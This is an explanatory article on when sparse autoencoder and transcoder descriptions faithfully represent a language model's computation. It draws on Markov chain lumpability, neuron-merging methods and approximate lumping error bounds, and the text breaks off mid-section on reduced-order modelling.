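# When a compressed description faithfully represents what a neural network computes

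## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the models built from them

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on text rather than from a programmer's design. Anyone who has the weights can read every number the network computes on the way to an answer, but it is much harder to work out what those numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to interpret them, and sparse autoencoders and transcoders are two of its main tools. Each is a second network trained to restate part of the first one's activity as a short list of active "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as French text or Polish surnames.

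*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind sparse autoencoders to neuroscientists who, in the 1990s, broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from language models with billions of weights. Safety auditors, who check models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, would like to read the list of features as an account of what the network is doing. Whether they can depends on how closely that list follows the network's computation. Engineers and mathematicians study this problem as model reduction, in which they replace a large system with a smaller one and then have to establish when the smaller one behaves like the original.

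### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically some thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

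h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. After any number of layers, then, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added since. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position, in the residual stream or at the input or output of a block.

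An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The classic non-linear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A few neurons nearly stand for a single concept, but many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

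The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition: the network has more features than dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which works tolerably well as long as few of them occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this caution. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and so don't overlap. Neurons that respond to several concepts are therefore a good reason to look for directions instead of single neurons, but they don't prove that those directions overlap.

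### Encoding and decoding an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for those directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. Each row of E measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The list z is the *code* of the activation. Training adjusts all four quantities to minimise

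‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a charge on active features, with λ setting the price.

Ideally, training would penalize the number of active features rather than their total size. But a tiny change in a feature's value almost never changes that number, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Penalizing the total size is a workable substitute, but it makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Newer designs avoid this problem. TopK SAEs keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and use an approximate gradient to penalize the number of active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the JumpReLU design in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs covering every layer of Google's Gemma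 3 models.

An SAE can represent three features in two-dimensional activations without loss, provided that only one is active. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the feature directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and all offsets are zero. If the activation is (2, 0), which is feature 1 at strength 2, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, giving the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly.

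If feature 2 is also active, at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). This code omits feature 2 and understates feature 1, and its reconstruction, (1.5, 0), misses a quarter of the vector's squared length. The code (2, 1, 0) reproduces the activation exactly and, with λ = 0.1, has a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.9. A step-by-step search would find this better code, but running a search for every activation does not scale to modern language models, so SAEs use a single pass through the encoder. (Training sets the encoder's weights separately from the decoder's, and can do better than this toy example.) No method can recover the features in every case. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none are active.

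### In what sense the description is short

An SAE's dictionary, its full set of features, is usually much larger than the activation it describes, and only the list of features active on a given input is short. In Gemma Scope 2, dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features, while training aims for between 10 and 150 active features at a time.

A sparse code can be roughly one eleventh as long as the activation it describes. An activation of 2,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 32,000 bits. If 100 features are active from a dictionary of 262,144, identifying them takes about 1,275 bits and recording their strengths takes another 1,600. This comparison leaves out the reconstruction error and the decoder matrix of about 524 million numbers, which is stored once and used for every input. The size of the dictionary does not measure how many concepts the network has, because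 engineers choose it in advance. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them were ever in use.

An SAE's short list of active features gives a smaller model only if activations that share a code lead to the same code at the next step. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability, and neither term of the SAE's loss penalizes violations of it.

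### Transcoders

An SAE restates what is present at one point in the network. It leaves open how the network got from one point to the next, and in particular what an MLP block did in between. A transcoder addresses this with the same two equations and a different target. It reads the *input* of an MLP block and tries to produce the block's *output*:

‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …), with z = ReLU(Ex + b)

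The result is a wider MLP that stands in for the original, with few active neurons on any one input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up the idea after others had proposed it without exploring it. Their main reason was a convenient piece of algebra. The residual stream is a sum, so a feature i in an early transcoder contributes directly to the encoder reading of a feature j in a later one by the amount

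zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the early feature's decoder direction and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder vector. The first factor changes with the input, while the second depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. If feature i is active at strength 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the reading of feature j, before j's own offset. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the path runs through all of the block's neurons, and no such fixed factor exists.

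Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed factor is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the original network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP. They also note that it covers only the direct path through the residual stream, with the attention patterns taken as given.

Whether a transcoder's approximation is as good as an SAE's seems to depend on who trained them. In a blind evaluation of 50 random features from each, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. They also found transcoders at least as good on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope paper, however, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both papers name uneven tuning as a possible cause, so neither result settles which method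 is better.

Two extensions are in common use. A skip transcoder adds a matrix from input to output that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to represent the rest. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature that reads at one layer write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a concept that persists through the network doesn't need a new feature at every layer. This takes a lot of compute and memory because the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth, and a 30-layer network needs 465.

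### Spliced models and replacement models

Researchers can test a reconstruction by putting it back into the network. In a *spliced model*, they run the original network up to a chosen layer, encode and decode the activation there, and pass the reconstruction to the remaining layers, whose weights are unchanged. A *replacement model* swaps every MLP block for a transcoder and keeps the original attention blocks. Later transcoders then read a residual stream that earlier ones have altered, so errors can build up. To study a single prompt, researchers often freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values and add back the reconstruction error at each layer, so that the model's output exactly matches the original network's on that prompt.

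Neither construction saves computation, because the spliced model still needs the whole original network and the replacement model usually has more weights than the network it replaces. Both are useful because we can compare their outputs with the original network's. The difference between these outputs is the *behavioural divergence*, which can be measured in several ways.

### The measures

Two measures concern the code and the reconstruction. *L0* is the average number of features active at once. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is

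average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and one is no better than always answering with the average, as *Mind the Tail* (2026) spells out. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is one minus this figure. (The unexplained part has a nickname, dark matter.) The two measures only make sense together, since an SAE that may use more features can nearly always reconstruct better.

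The remaining measures look at the model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The plainest measure of damage is the *increase in cross-entropy* after the swap. *Loss recovered* puts that increase on a scale. In *Aligned Training* (2026) the formula is

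(H\* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

where H is the original loss, H\* is the loss with reconstructions, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

A high loss-recovered score can hide a substantial drop in performance. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0, the spliced model's is 3.35, and zeroing the layer gives 10.0. Loss recovered is then 95 per cent, yet the increase of 0.35 means that the spliced model gives the correct token, on (geometric) average, only about 70 per cent of the probability that the original gave it. The score also depends on the baseline. Some researchers replace the layer's activations with their average instead of zeros. If that gives a loss of 6.5, the same SAE recovers 90 per cent, so scores that use different baselines are not comparable.

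Cross-entropy can also hide losses on some tokens behind gains on others. The *KL divergence* compares the full distributions instead. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original probability and q the altered one, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Top-1 agreement*, a cruder measure, is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses both measures, computing KL over only the 100 leading tokens, and reports a top-1 agreement of 98.7 per cent for a replacement model of a 0.6-billion-parameter network.

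Top-token agreement and KL divergence can disagree about which of two changes is larger. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the altered model gives them 40% and 60%, the top token changes and the KL divergence is 0.08. If the probabilities instead go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the top token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23, nearly three times as large. The second change may well be the one that matters for an audit concerned with rare behaviour.

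### Four things "faithful" can mean

Papers on these tools often use the word "faithful" in different senses. Dunefsky and colleagues apply it to the squared-error term in the transcoder's loss and later to the increase in cross-entropy after the swap. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels and warn that one level does not always imply the next. Judging a compressed description requires separating four claims.

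The weakest is that the *vectors match*, meaning the reconstruction lies close to the true activation. Fraction of variance unexplained measures this, and it weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that variation. In a 2024 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 features near one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's outputs and later activations had two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the network's predictions.

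The spliced model and the behavioural measures test a second claim, that the *outputs match*. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the spliced version of a language model to derive a guarantee about the model's loss. They are unusually careful to state that their "predictive faithfulness" does not show whether single features are meaningful or have causal effects.

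A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently. For example, an MLP might add numbers by combining their digits in some general way, while its transcoder has a separate feature for each sum in the training data. Their answers would match on the training examples, but the transcoder would fail on unfamiliar sums. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the claim that the *intermediate steps match* as well, and it matters most on unfamiliar inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) partially tests this by comparing the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which list how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes along at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP may respond along many more, so the study also calculates the best score that any sparse replacement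 could achieve.

The last claim is that *interventions have matching effects*. Researchers switch a feature off, or turn it up, and check whether the original network changes in the way the description predicts. Barez and colleagues ask that such a test show that removing the feature removes the behaviour, that activating it alone produces the behaviour, and that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Good scores on ordinary text do not guarantee any of this, because an edit can push the activation to values that no ordinary text produces, and the scores do not measure whether the reconstruction matches the original network at those values.

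## Exact conditions for a smaller model to follow a larger one

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when a small Markov chain can follow a larger one exactly in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. A Markov chain jumps between states at random, and the probability of each jump depends only on the current state. Engineers model computer systems this way and often end up with too many states to analyse. They can shrink the model by sorting the states into groups and treating each group as one state, but the result is usually no longer a Markov chain.

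It still is one if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of jumping into each group, their own included. In symbols, for any groups A and B and any states s and s′ in A,

sum of p(t | s) over all t in B = sum of p(t | s′) over all t in B

where p(t | s) is the probability of jumping from s to t. A chain that satisfies this for some grouping is *lumpable* with respect to it.

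### A chain with three states

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| State 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose we merge states 1 and 2 into a group A. The chance of landing in A is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from state 1 and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 from state 2. The chance of moving to state 3 is 0.3 from both. So the condition holds, and the smaller chain has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). States 1 and 2 are not interchangeable, since the chain is more likely to stay in state 2 than in state 1, but that difference does not affect when the chain leaves A.

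Merging states 2 and 3 does not produce a Markov chain, because the probability of moving from the merged state to state 1 depends on how the chain got there. The probability of moving to state 1 is 0.1 from state 2 and 0.2 from state 3. If the chain has just arrived from state 1, the probability of returning on the next step is 0.16, because 40 per cent of such arrivals are in state 2 and 60 per cent are in state 3.

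Merging states 1 and 3 also works, since both lead to state 2 with probability 0.2. This chain therefore has two exact reductions, so exactness doesn't single out one correct small model. Neither reduction can replace the other. For example, the model that merges 1 and 2 can't predict visits to state 2. The chain is unusual in allowing both mergers. Most ways of merging states fail, as Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world*, a mathematical study of when large-scale patterns follow their own rules.

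### Strong and weak lumpability

Kemeny and Snell's condition depends only on the jump probabilities, so when it holds, the smaller chain is correct from any starting distribution. This property is called *strong* lumpability. A chain is *weakly* lumpable if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

Rosas and colleagues give an example of a chain with four states. The chain jumps from states 1 and 3 to 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. Group A contains states 1 and 2, and group B contains 3 and 4. The condition fails as badly as it can, because state 1 always leads to A and state 2 always leads to B. Yet if all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups has the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. Every jump into A lands on state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so knowing the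 past groups never helps to tell them apart.

The coin then models the groups perfectly, but only for that kind of start. If the chain starts in state 1, the next group is certain to be A, but the coin model gives A a probability of one half.

We can tell the two cases apart by comparing the uncertainty about the next group given only the current group with the uncertainty given the exact state. In the coin example, the first is one bit and the second is zero. In the three-state chain with states 1 and 2 merged, they are equal. Rosas and colleagues use the result that the two uncertainties are equal if and only if the chain is strongly lumpable, provided that the chain has settled into its long-run statistics, can get from any state to any other, and isn't locked into a fixed cycle.

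### The same condition for one layer

A layer of a neural network is simpler in one respect, because it involves no chance: the same input always gives the same output. Let f be the layer. Let φ be a reduction map that sends each input of the layer to a summary, and let ψ do the same for its outputs. A reduced layer g follows f exactly if, for every input x,

ψ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)), or in short ψ∘f = g∘φ

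Running the full layer and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the small layer. Such a g exists exactly when inputs that φ merges have outputs that ψ merges:

if φ(x) = φ(x′), then ψ(f(x)) = ψ(f(x′))

To prove the condition is necessary, suppose g exists and φ(x) = φ(x′). Then g has the same input in both cases, so the output summaries ψ(f(x)) and ψ(f(x′)) are equal. To prove it is sufficient, suppose the condition holds. For each summary s, we can choose any x with φ(x) = s and define g(s) = ψ(f(x)). The condition guarantees that every such x gives the same value.

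For example, suppose a layer turns two numbers a and b into 2a + 2b and a − b, and φ keeps only the sum a + b. Then φ maps both (1, 4) and (2, 3) to 5. If ψ keeps only the first output, both inputs give 10, and the reduced layer doubles its input. If ψ also keeps the second output, which is −3 for one input and −1 for the other, no reduced layer exists, because it would have to map 5 to two different results. Whether φ is an exact reduction therefore depends on which outputs ψ keeps.

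The maps φ and ψ may differ from layer to layer, which matters because a transformer's layers all have different weights. Hoessly (2024), in *Reductions of discrete Bayesian networks via lumping*, studies merging of this kind in networks of random variables, and connects it to Markov chains whose probabilities change at every step. When the output map of each layer is the input map of the next and the condition holds throughout, the reduced layers can run one after another to any depth without error. (Attention mixes token positions, so for an attention block x has to stand for the activations at all positions together.)

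### Exact reductions that are useless

Two reductions always satisfy the condition. The identity map satisfies it because it merges no activations. A constant ψ satisfies it whatever the layer does, because it sends every output to the same summary. Rosas and colleagues place these two maps at opposite ends of the ordering of all possible summaries. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which part of a system is pure noise. The noise is a self-contained process but computes nothing.

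To rule out the constant map, one has to decide in advance which outputs the small model must keep. For a language model, this could be the full distribution over next tokens or something narrower, such as whether the model refuses a request. Keeping the chosen outputs still isn't enough. Suppose the summary of each activation is the answer that the rest of the network will compute from it. This reduction is exact at every layer and keeps all the outputs, but each reduced layer only copies the answer forward, so an auditor would learn nothing about how the network reached it. A summary can therefore be rejected for being inexact, but an exact summary must also be readable and easy to compute from the activation to explain anything.

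### Closure, and what happens when inputs shift

Rosas and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a summary of a detailed process can be self-contained. Both the process and the summary unfold over time.

*Informational closure* holds when the summary's past predicts the summary's future as well as the full detailed past does.

*Causal closure* compares two ways of grouping histories. Detailed histories belong to the same class when they give the same forecast for the summary, and the summary's own histories are grouped by the same rule. The summary is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. They add that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description omits nothing relevant. This requirement is easier to meet for a neural network than for a brain, because researchers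 can record every number in the network.

*Computational closure* is a weaker condition than informational closure. Detailed histories belong to the same class if they give the same forecast for the detailed process, and computational closure requires only that each of the summary's classes be a merger of these detailed classes. In the four-state chain, the coin model has a single class because past tosses don't help predict the next one. Merging all the detailed classes produces that single class, so the coin model is computationally closed. It isn't informationally closed, because knowing the exact state would reveal the next group with certainty.

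Rosas and colleagues link informational closure to strong lumpability and computational closure to weak lumpability. Informational closure therefore depends mostly on the rules for moving from one state to the next. Computational closure also depends on how often each state occurs, so even a small shift from the usual frequencies can break it.

Their theorems assume a process whose statistics don't change over time. A pass through a stack of different layers isn't such a process, so the warning applies to networks only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Suppose that on ordinary text, activations with a certain summary lead to result P 99 per cent of the time and to result Q otherwise. A reduced model that always predicts P is then right 99 per cent of the time. If someone writes prompts whose activations have the same summary but lead to P and Q equally often, its accuracy drops to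 50 per cent, although neither the network nor the summary has changed. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a review of sparse coding in neural networks, lists how these methods behave on inputs unlike their training data as an open question.

Informational closure is also looser than lumpability in one way, because the summary's past values can help predict its next one. For example, suppose a chain cycles through states a, b, c and d, with a and b in group A and c and d in group B, so the groups run AABBAABB. The current group doesn't determine the next one, but the current and previous groups together do. The summary is therefore informationally closed even though the chain isn't lumpable. Similarly, the codes from two successive layers of a language model might together determine what happens next even if neither does alone.

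### Merging neurons exactly

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies exact merging to neurons rather than activations, aiming to produce smaller networks that are easier to verify and explain. A bisimulation matches states that behave alike at every step. In Prabhakar's version, two neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias (constant offset) and the same total incoming weight from each group of neurons in the previous layer.

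In one of Prabhakar's examples, two neurons in the first hidden layer form a group, meaning they always have the same value v. One neuron in the next layer gives them weights 1 and 3, and another gives them weights 2 and 2. Both receive 4v from the group, so they can merge into one neuron with an incoming weight of 4. Repeating the argument layer by layer proves that the smaller network gives the same output as the original on every input. Prabhakar also gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network obtainable this way, but concedes that for many networks it won't be much smaller than the original.

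*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) loosens the condition for ReLU layers. If one neuron's incoming weights and bias are all twice another's, its output is always twice as large, because ReLU(2y) = 2 × ReLU(y). Suppose the next layer gives the smaller output a weight of 3 and the larger output a weight of 0.5. Deleting the neuron with the larger output and raising the other's weight to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 leaves the network's output unchanged. This works for any positive ratio and requires no data.

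If a neuron's incoming weights are the sum of those of two other neurons, its output equals the sum of their outputs only when their inputs to ReLU have the same sign. With inputs of 3 and −2, the third neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, while the outputs of the other two add up to 3.

Ressi and colleagues tested their method on layers that they had made redundant by hand. In one setup for recognising handwritten digits, they kept the incoming weights of 32 neurons in a layer of 128, replaced the other 96 neurons' weights with combinations of those, and retrained the rest of the network. Removing the redundant neurons left the output unchanged when all the weights were positive, but accuracy fell quickly when signs were mixed. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't show how much exact redundancy ordinary training produces. Ressi and colleagues also note that a layer with only positive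 weights lacks the non-linearity that networks need to learn. The more recent *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives up exactness to merge more neurons, combining those whose outputs are only similar on a sample of inputs.

Kemeny and Snell add up the probabilities that lead *out* of each merged state, whereas Prabhakar and Ressi and colleagues add up the weights that lead *into* each merged neuron. The merged neurons always carry equal or proportional values, so deleting one discards only a duplicate. Different activations that the network can produce therefore stay different after the merger. An SAE, by contrast, can give different activations the same code, and exactness then requires that the difference have no consequences.

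### Systems that receive inputs as they run

A Markov chain takes no input, so lumping must be extended to cover a chatbot, which receives new text as it runs. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) extends it to systems with inputs and outputs, called transducers (unrelated to transcoders). A transducer has an internal memory state. At each step it takes an input, gives an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. A reduction merges memory states while leaving the inputs and outputs unchanged. The paper proves that a map on memory states is a reduction exactly when, for every input, the states it merges give each output with the same probability and then lead to each merged state with the same probability. It also proves that the reduced system then can't be distinguished from the original by its inputs and outputs.

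This theory was developed for simulated worlds in which to test AI agents, but the requirement that a reduction be correct for every input matters just as much when the system is the language model itself. If two internal states lead to the same replies after almost any continuation of a conversation, but different replies after one particular trigger phrase, an exact reduction has to keep them separate, however rare the phrase. A reduction that only has to be right on average over ordinary text can merge them with almost no increase in average error.

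The same paper gives a reason not to equate the smallest exact model with the most informative one. Merging equivalent states doesn't always produce the smallest system. Allowing negative internal "probabilities" can shrink it further without changing its outward behaviour, but then nobody can sample or interpret the internal states. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks of such systems and works out when whole blocks can merge without any visible effect.

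### Which activations share an SAE code

None of these papers tests its condition on SAEs, so what follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Here, φ is the SAE's encoder and f is the network from the encoded layer onwards. We first need to establish which activations φ merges.

Suppose that k features are active on an activation of d numbers. The value of each active feature i is eᵢ · x + bᵢ, where eᵢ is its encoder vector. If the activation moves by a small amount v, this value stays the same exactly when

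eᵢ · v = 0

That gives k equations for the d numbers in v, so at least d − k independent directions solve all of them. The inactive features add no equations, because each lies below its threshold and stays there if the movement is small enough, except for a feature exactly on its threshold. The activation can therefore move in at least d − k dimensions without changing its code.

With d = 2,304 and k = 60, that is 2,244 dimensions, or about 97 per cent of the total. The count doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The same reasoning applies to TopK SAEs, such as those with 32 active features in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), as long as the movement doesn't change which features are the largest.

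In the toy SAE of the previous section, which has three features in two dimensions, different activations can share a code. The activation (1.5, 0) has the code (1.5, 0, 0). Since d − k = 1, there is one free direction, which is vertical, and every activation from (1.5, −0.87) to (1.5, 0.87) has this same code. The middle of that line is feature 1 alone at strength 1.5. The upper end is feature 1 at strength 2 together with feature 2 at strength 1, and the lower end is the same with feature 3 in place of feature 2. The same code therefore represents three different combinations of features, and it omits an active feature in two of them. *From superposition to sparse codes* attributes this kind of failure to the encoder, which is too simple to recover every sparse combination.

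The number of dimensions does not determine how far the activation can move. Every inactive feature limits that distance, and a dictionary of 262,144 features with 60 active has 262,084 inactive ones. Some of them are probably close to their thresholds, so the activation may be able to move only a tiny distance in some directions.

### When the rest of the network ignores the difference

The activations that share a code form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. An SAE code is therefore an exact reduction if, everywhere in each such region, small movements along the free directions leave the outputs of interest unchanged. In other words, each row of the network's Jacobian, which has one row per output, must be a linear combination of the k active encoder vectors. The outputs can then respond to small changes in at most 60 independent directions out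 of 2,304, and these must be directions the encoder measures.

The condition almost certainly fails for the full next-token distribution. At the last layer, the network rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. There are usually far more tokens than dimensions, so changing the rescaled activation in any direction will normally change the scores. Rescaling removes changes in the activation's length, and adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities, but these exceptions cover at most two dimensions. The remaining free directions, more than 2,200 of them, all affect the probabilities. The same problem arises at earlier layers, because the residual stream is a running sum and a movement there persists to the end unless later blocks happen to cancel it exactly.

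One of two ways to soften this conclusion is to require the smaller model to match only the network's top-ranked token. A small change in an activation then has no effect on the output unless two tokens are nearly tied for first place, so many more activations can be merged safely. But the resulting model contains no information about behaviour that the network gives a probability of 1 per cent, which a safety audit may well need to detect.

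The other is to consider only activations the network actually produces. The network may never use most of the free directions, or may use them with little effect. In the experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, scrambling one high-variance direction barely changed the predictions, so even large variations can be nearly irrelevant. But this restriction also makes the exact condition almost trivial to satisfy. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and feature values are continuous, so two different prompts will rarely produce exactly the same code. If no two do, the encoder merges nothing and passes the test trivially, as the identity map does. The condition is a real constraint for someone who reads only the *names* of the active features, because that much coarser summary merges many real activations.

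The useful condition is that *similar* codes must have *similar* consequences. It lies between a condition that is almost certainly false and one that is almost vacuous, and it requires approximate lumpability and bounds on the error.

### Perfect reconstruction is sufficient but not necessary

If an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, its code is an exact reduction, because two activations with the same code have the same reconstruction and so must be the same activation. The reduced layer decodes the code, runs the original layer, and encodes the output. Such a code simplifies the network only in the way a good change of notation does. Perfect reconstruction is also a strong requirement, because with k active features the reconstructions lie on flat pieces of at most k dimensions, and every activation would have to lie on one of those pieces.

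Exactness doesn't require accurate reconstruction. If an SAE at the last layer returns every activation at half its true length, it misses a quarter of each vector's squared length, but the token probabilities stay the same because the network rescales activations to a fixed length before computing them. In the toy SAE, the activation (1.5, 0.87) comes back as (1.5, 0), which also misses a quarter. If later layers depend only on the first number, this loss has no effect. If a later neuron computes ReLU of the second number, it outputs 0 instead of 0.87, even though the reconstruction error is the same.

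Splicing the reconstruction into the network is a more relevant test, but it tests the encoder and decoder together. If the spliced model matches the original on every input, the outputs depend only on the code, so the reduction is exact. A mismatch doesn't prove that the code lost information, because a decoder that returned zeros for every code would ruin the outputs even if the code held everything the later layers needed.

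Encoding the reconstruction a second time can settle some of these cases. If it gets the same code as the original activation but leads to a different output, the encoder merges two activations that the network distinguishes, which directly violates the condition. The network might never produce the reconstructed activation by itself, so one could instead look for pairs of real activations with nearly identical codes and swap one for the other. One could also train two predictors of the next layer's code, one from the current code and one from the full activation, and measure how much better the second does. This gap corresponds to the one-bit difference in the coin example.

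Searches up to December 2026 found no study that tests SAE codes for lumpability in this way, though one may exist. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses the word "closure" in a different sense. It groups attention heads that tend to be active together, switches off each group, and counts the group as closed if the damage is of the predicted kind and clearly greater than for random groups. This shows that a group matters, but not that its current state determines its next one. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) comes closer to the question of which movements the later layers ignore. It borrows the idea of observability from control theory, where an internal change is unobservable if it never affects the output, and notes that little earlier work had applied this idea to the neurons of standard feedforward networks.

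## Approximate conditions and how errors grow

When a grouping of states narrowly fails Kemeny and Snell's condition, the smaller chain can still follow the larger one to within a known error. The calculation needs three tables. Q lists the rates of jumping between detailed states, and q lists the rates that the smaller chain uses. C has a row for each detailed state and a column for each group, with a 1 where the state belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product QC then gives each detailed state's total rate into each group, while Cq gives the rate that the smaller chain assumes for it. Timár, Ward and Simon (2026), in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, call the difference

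QC − Cq

the approximate lumping discrepancy. It is zero when the lumping is exact, and a grouping is approximately lumpable when every entry is small. The formula also works with jump probabilities in place of rates.

### A small violation over many steps

In the three-state chain used earlier, states 1 and 2 both led to state 3 with probability 0.3. Suppose row 2 changes to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). State 2 now leads to state 3 with probability 0.4, so no single probability is right for both states in the group. A merged value of 0.35 is off by 0.05 for each.

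Let p̂ be the smaller chain's estimate of the probability of being in state 3. At each step the new estimate is 0.35(1 − p̂) + 0.6p̂, which equals 0.35 + 0.25p̂. An existing error therefore shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the merger adds at most 0.05:

new error ≤ 0.25 × old error + 0.05

From a correct start, the limits on the error are 0.05, 0.0625, 0.0656 and so on, never exceeding 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.067. Earlier errors shrink because the chain contracts, meaning that its next state depends only weakly on its current group.

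The actual error is often much smaller than this. In the long run, the true chain spends 46.9 per cent of its time in state 3, and the smaller chain predicts 46.7 per cent. The errors for states 1 and 2 nearly cancel because they have opposite signs and the chain visits the two states about equally often. But if the chain starts in state 2, the first prediction is wrong by the full 0.05. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) reports the same contrast more generally, with bounds that are tight for probabilities at particular times but not for long-run averages.

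0.35 is the plain average of 0.3 and 0.4. Timár and colleagues use the plain average because it minimises the sum of the discrepancy's squared entries. Weighting the two states by how often the chain visits them gives about 0.354 instead, which makes the long-run prediction exact but increases the error from state 1. Training an SAE on ordinary text resembles the weighted version, because common activations count for more than rare ones.

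A better grouping can eliminate the discrepancy. Ward, Timár and Simon (2025), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, consider an epidemic among three people in a row, where each person can infect only their neighbours. Grouping the eight detailed states by the number of infected people gives four groups, but two of these merge different situations. When one person is infected, the disease can spread to two people if that person is in the middle, but to only one if that person is at an end. When two people are infected, the healthy person has two infected neighbours if they are in the middle, but only one if they are at an end. Also recording whether the middle person is infected gives six groups and makes the lumping exact. Ward and colleagues recommend starting from the full chain because informal averaging introduces errors that nobody has measured. They trace a controversy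 over when epidemics take off in certain networks to such averaging.

### What the discarded part does later

Engineers who simulate air flow or heat have a similar problem, since a simulation may track millions of numbers. Their methods for shrinking it go by the name of reduced-order modelling. A common first step is proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which takes many snapshots of the full state and finds the directions, or modes, along which they vary most. Statisticians know the same calculation as principal component analysis. If the columns of U are the modes to keep, and f advances the full state x by one step, the reduced model is

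z = Uᵀx

z_next = Uᵀf(Uz)

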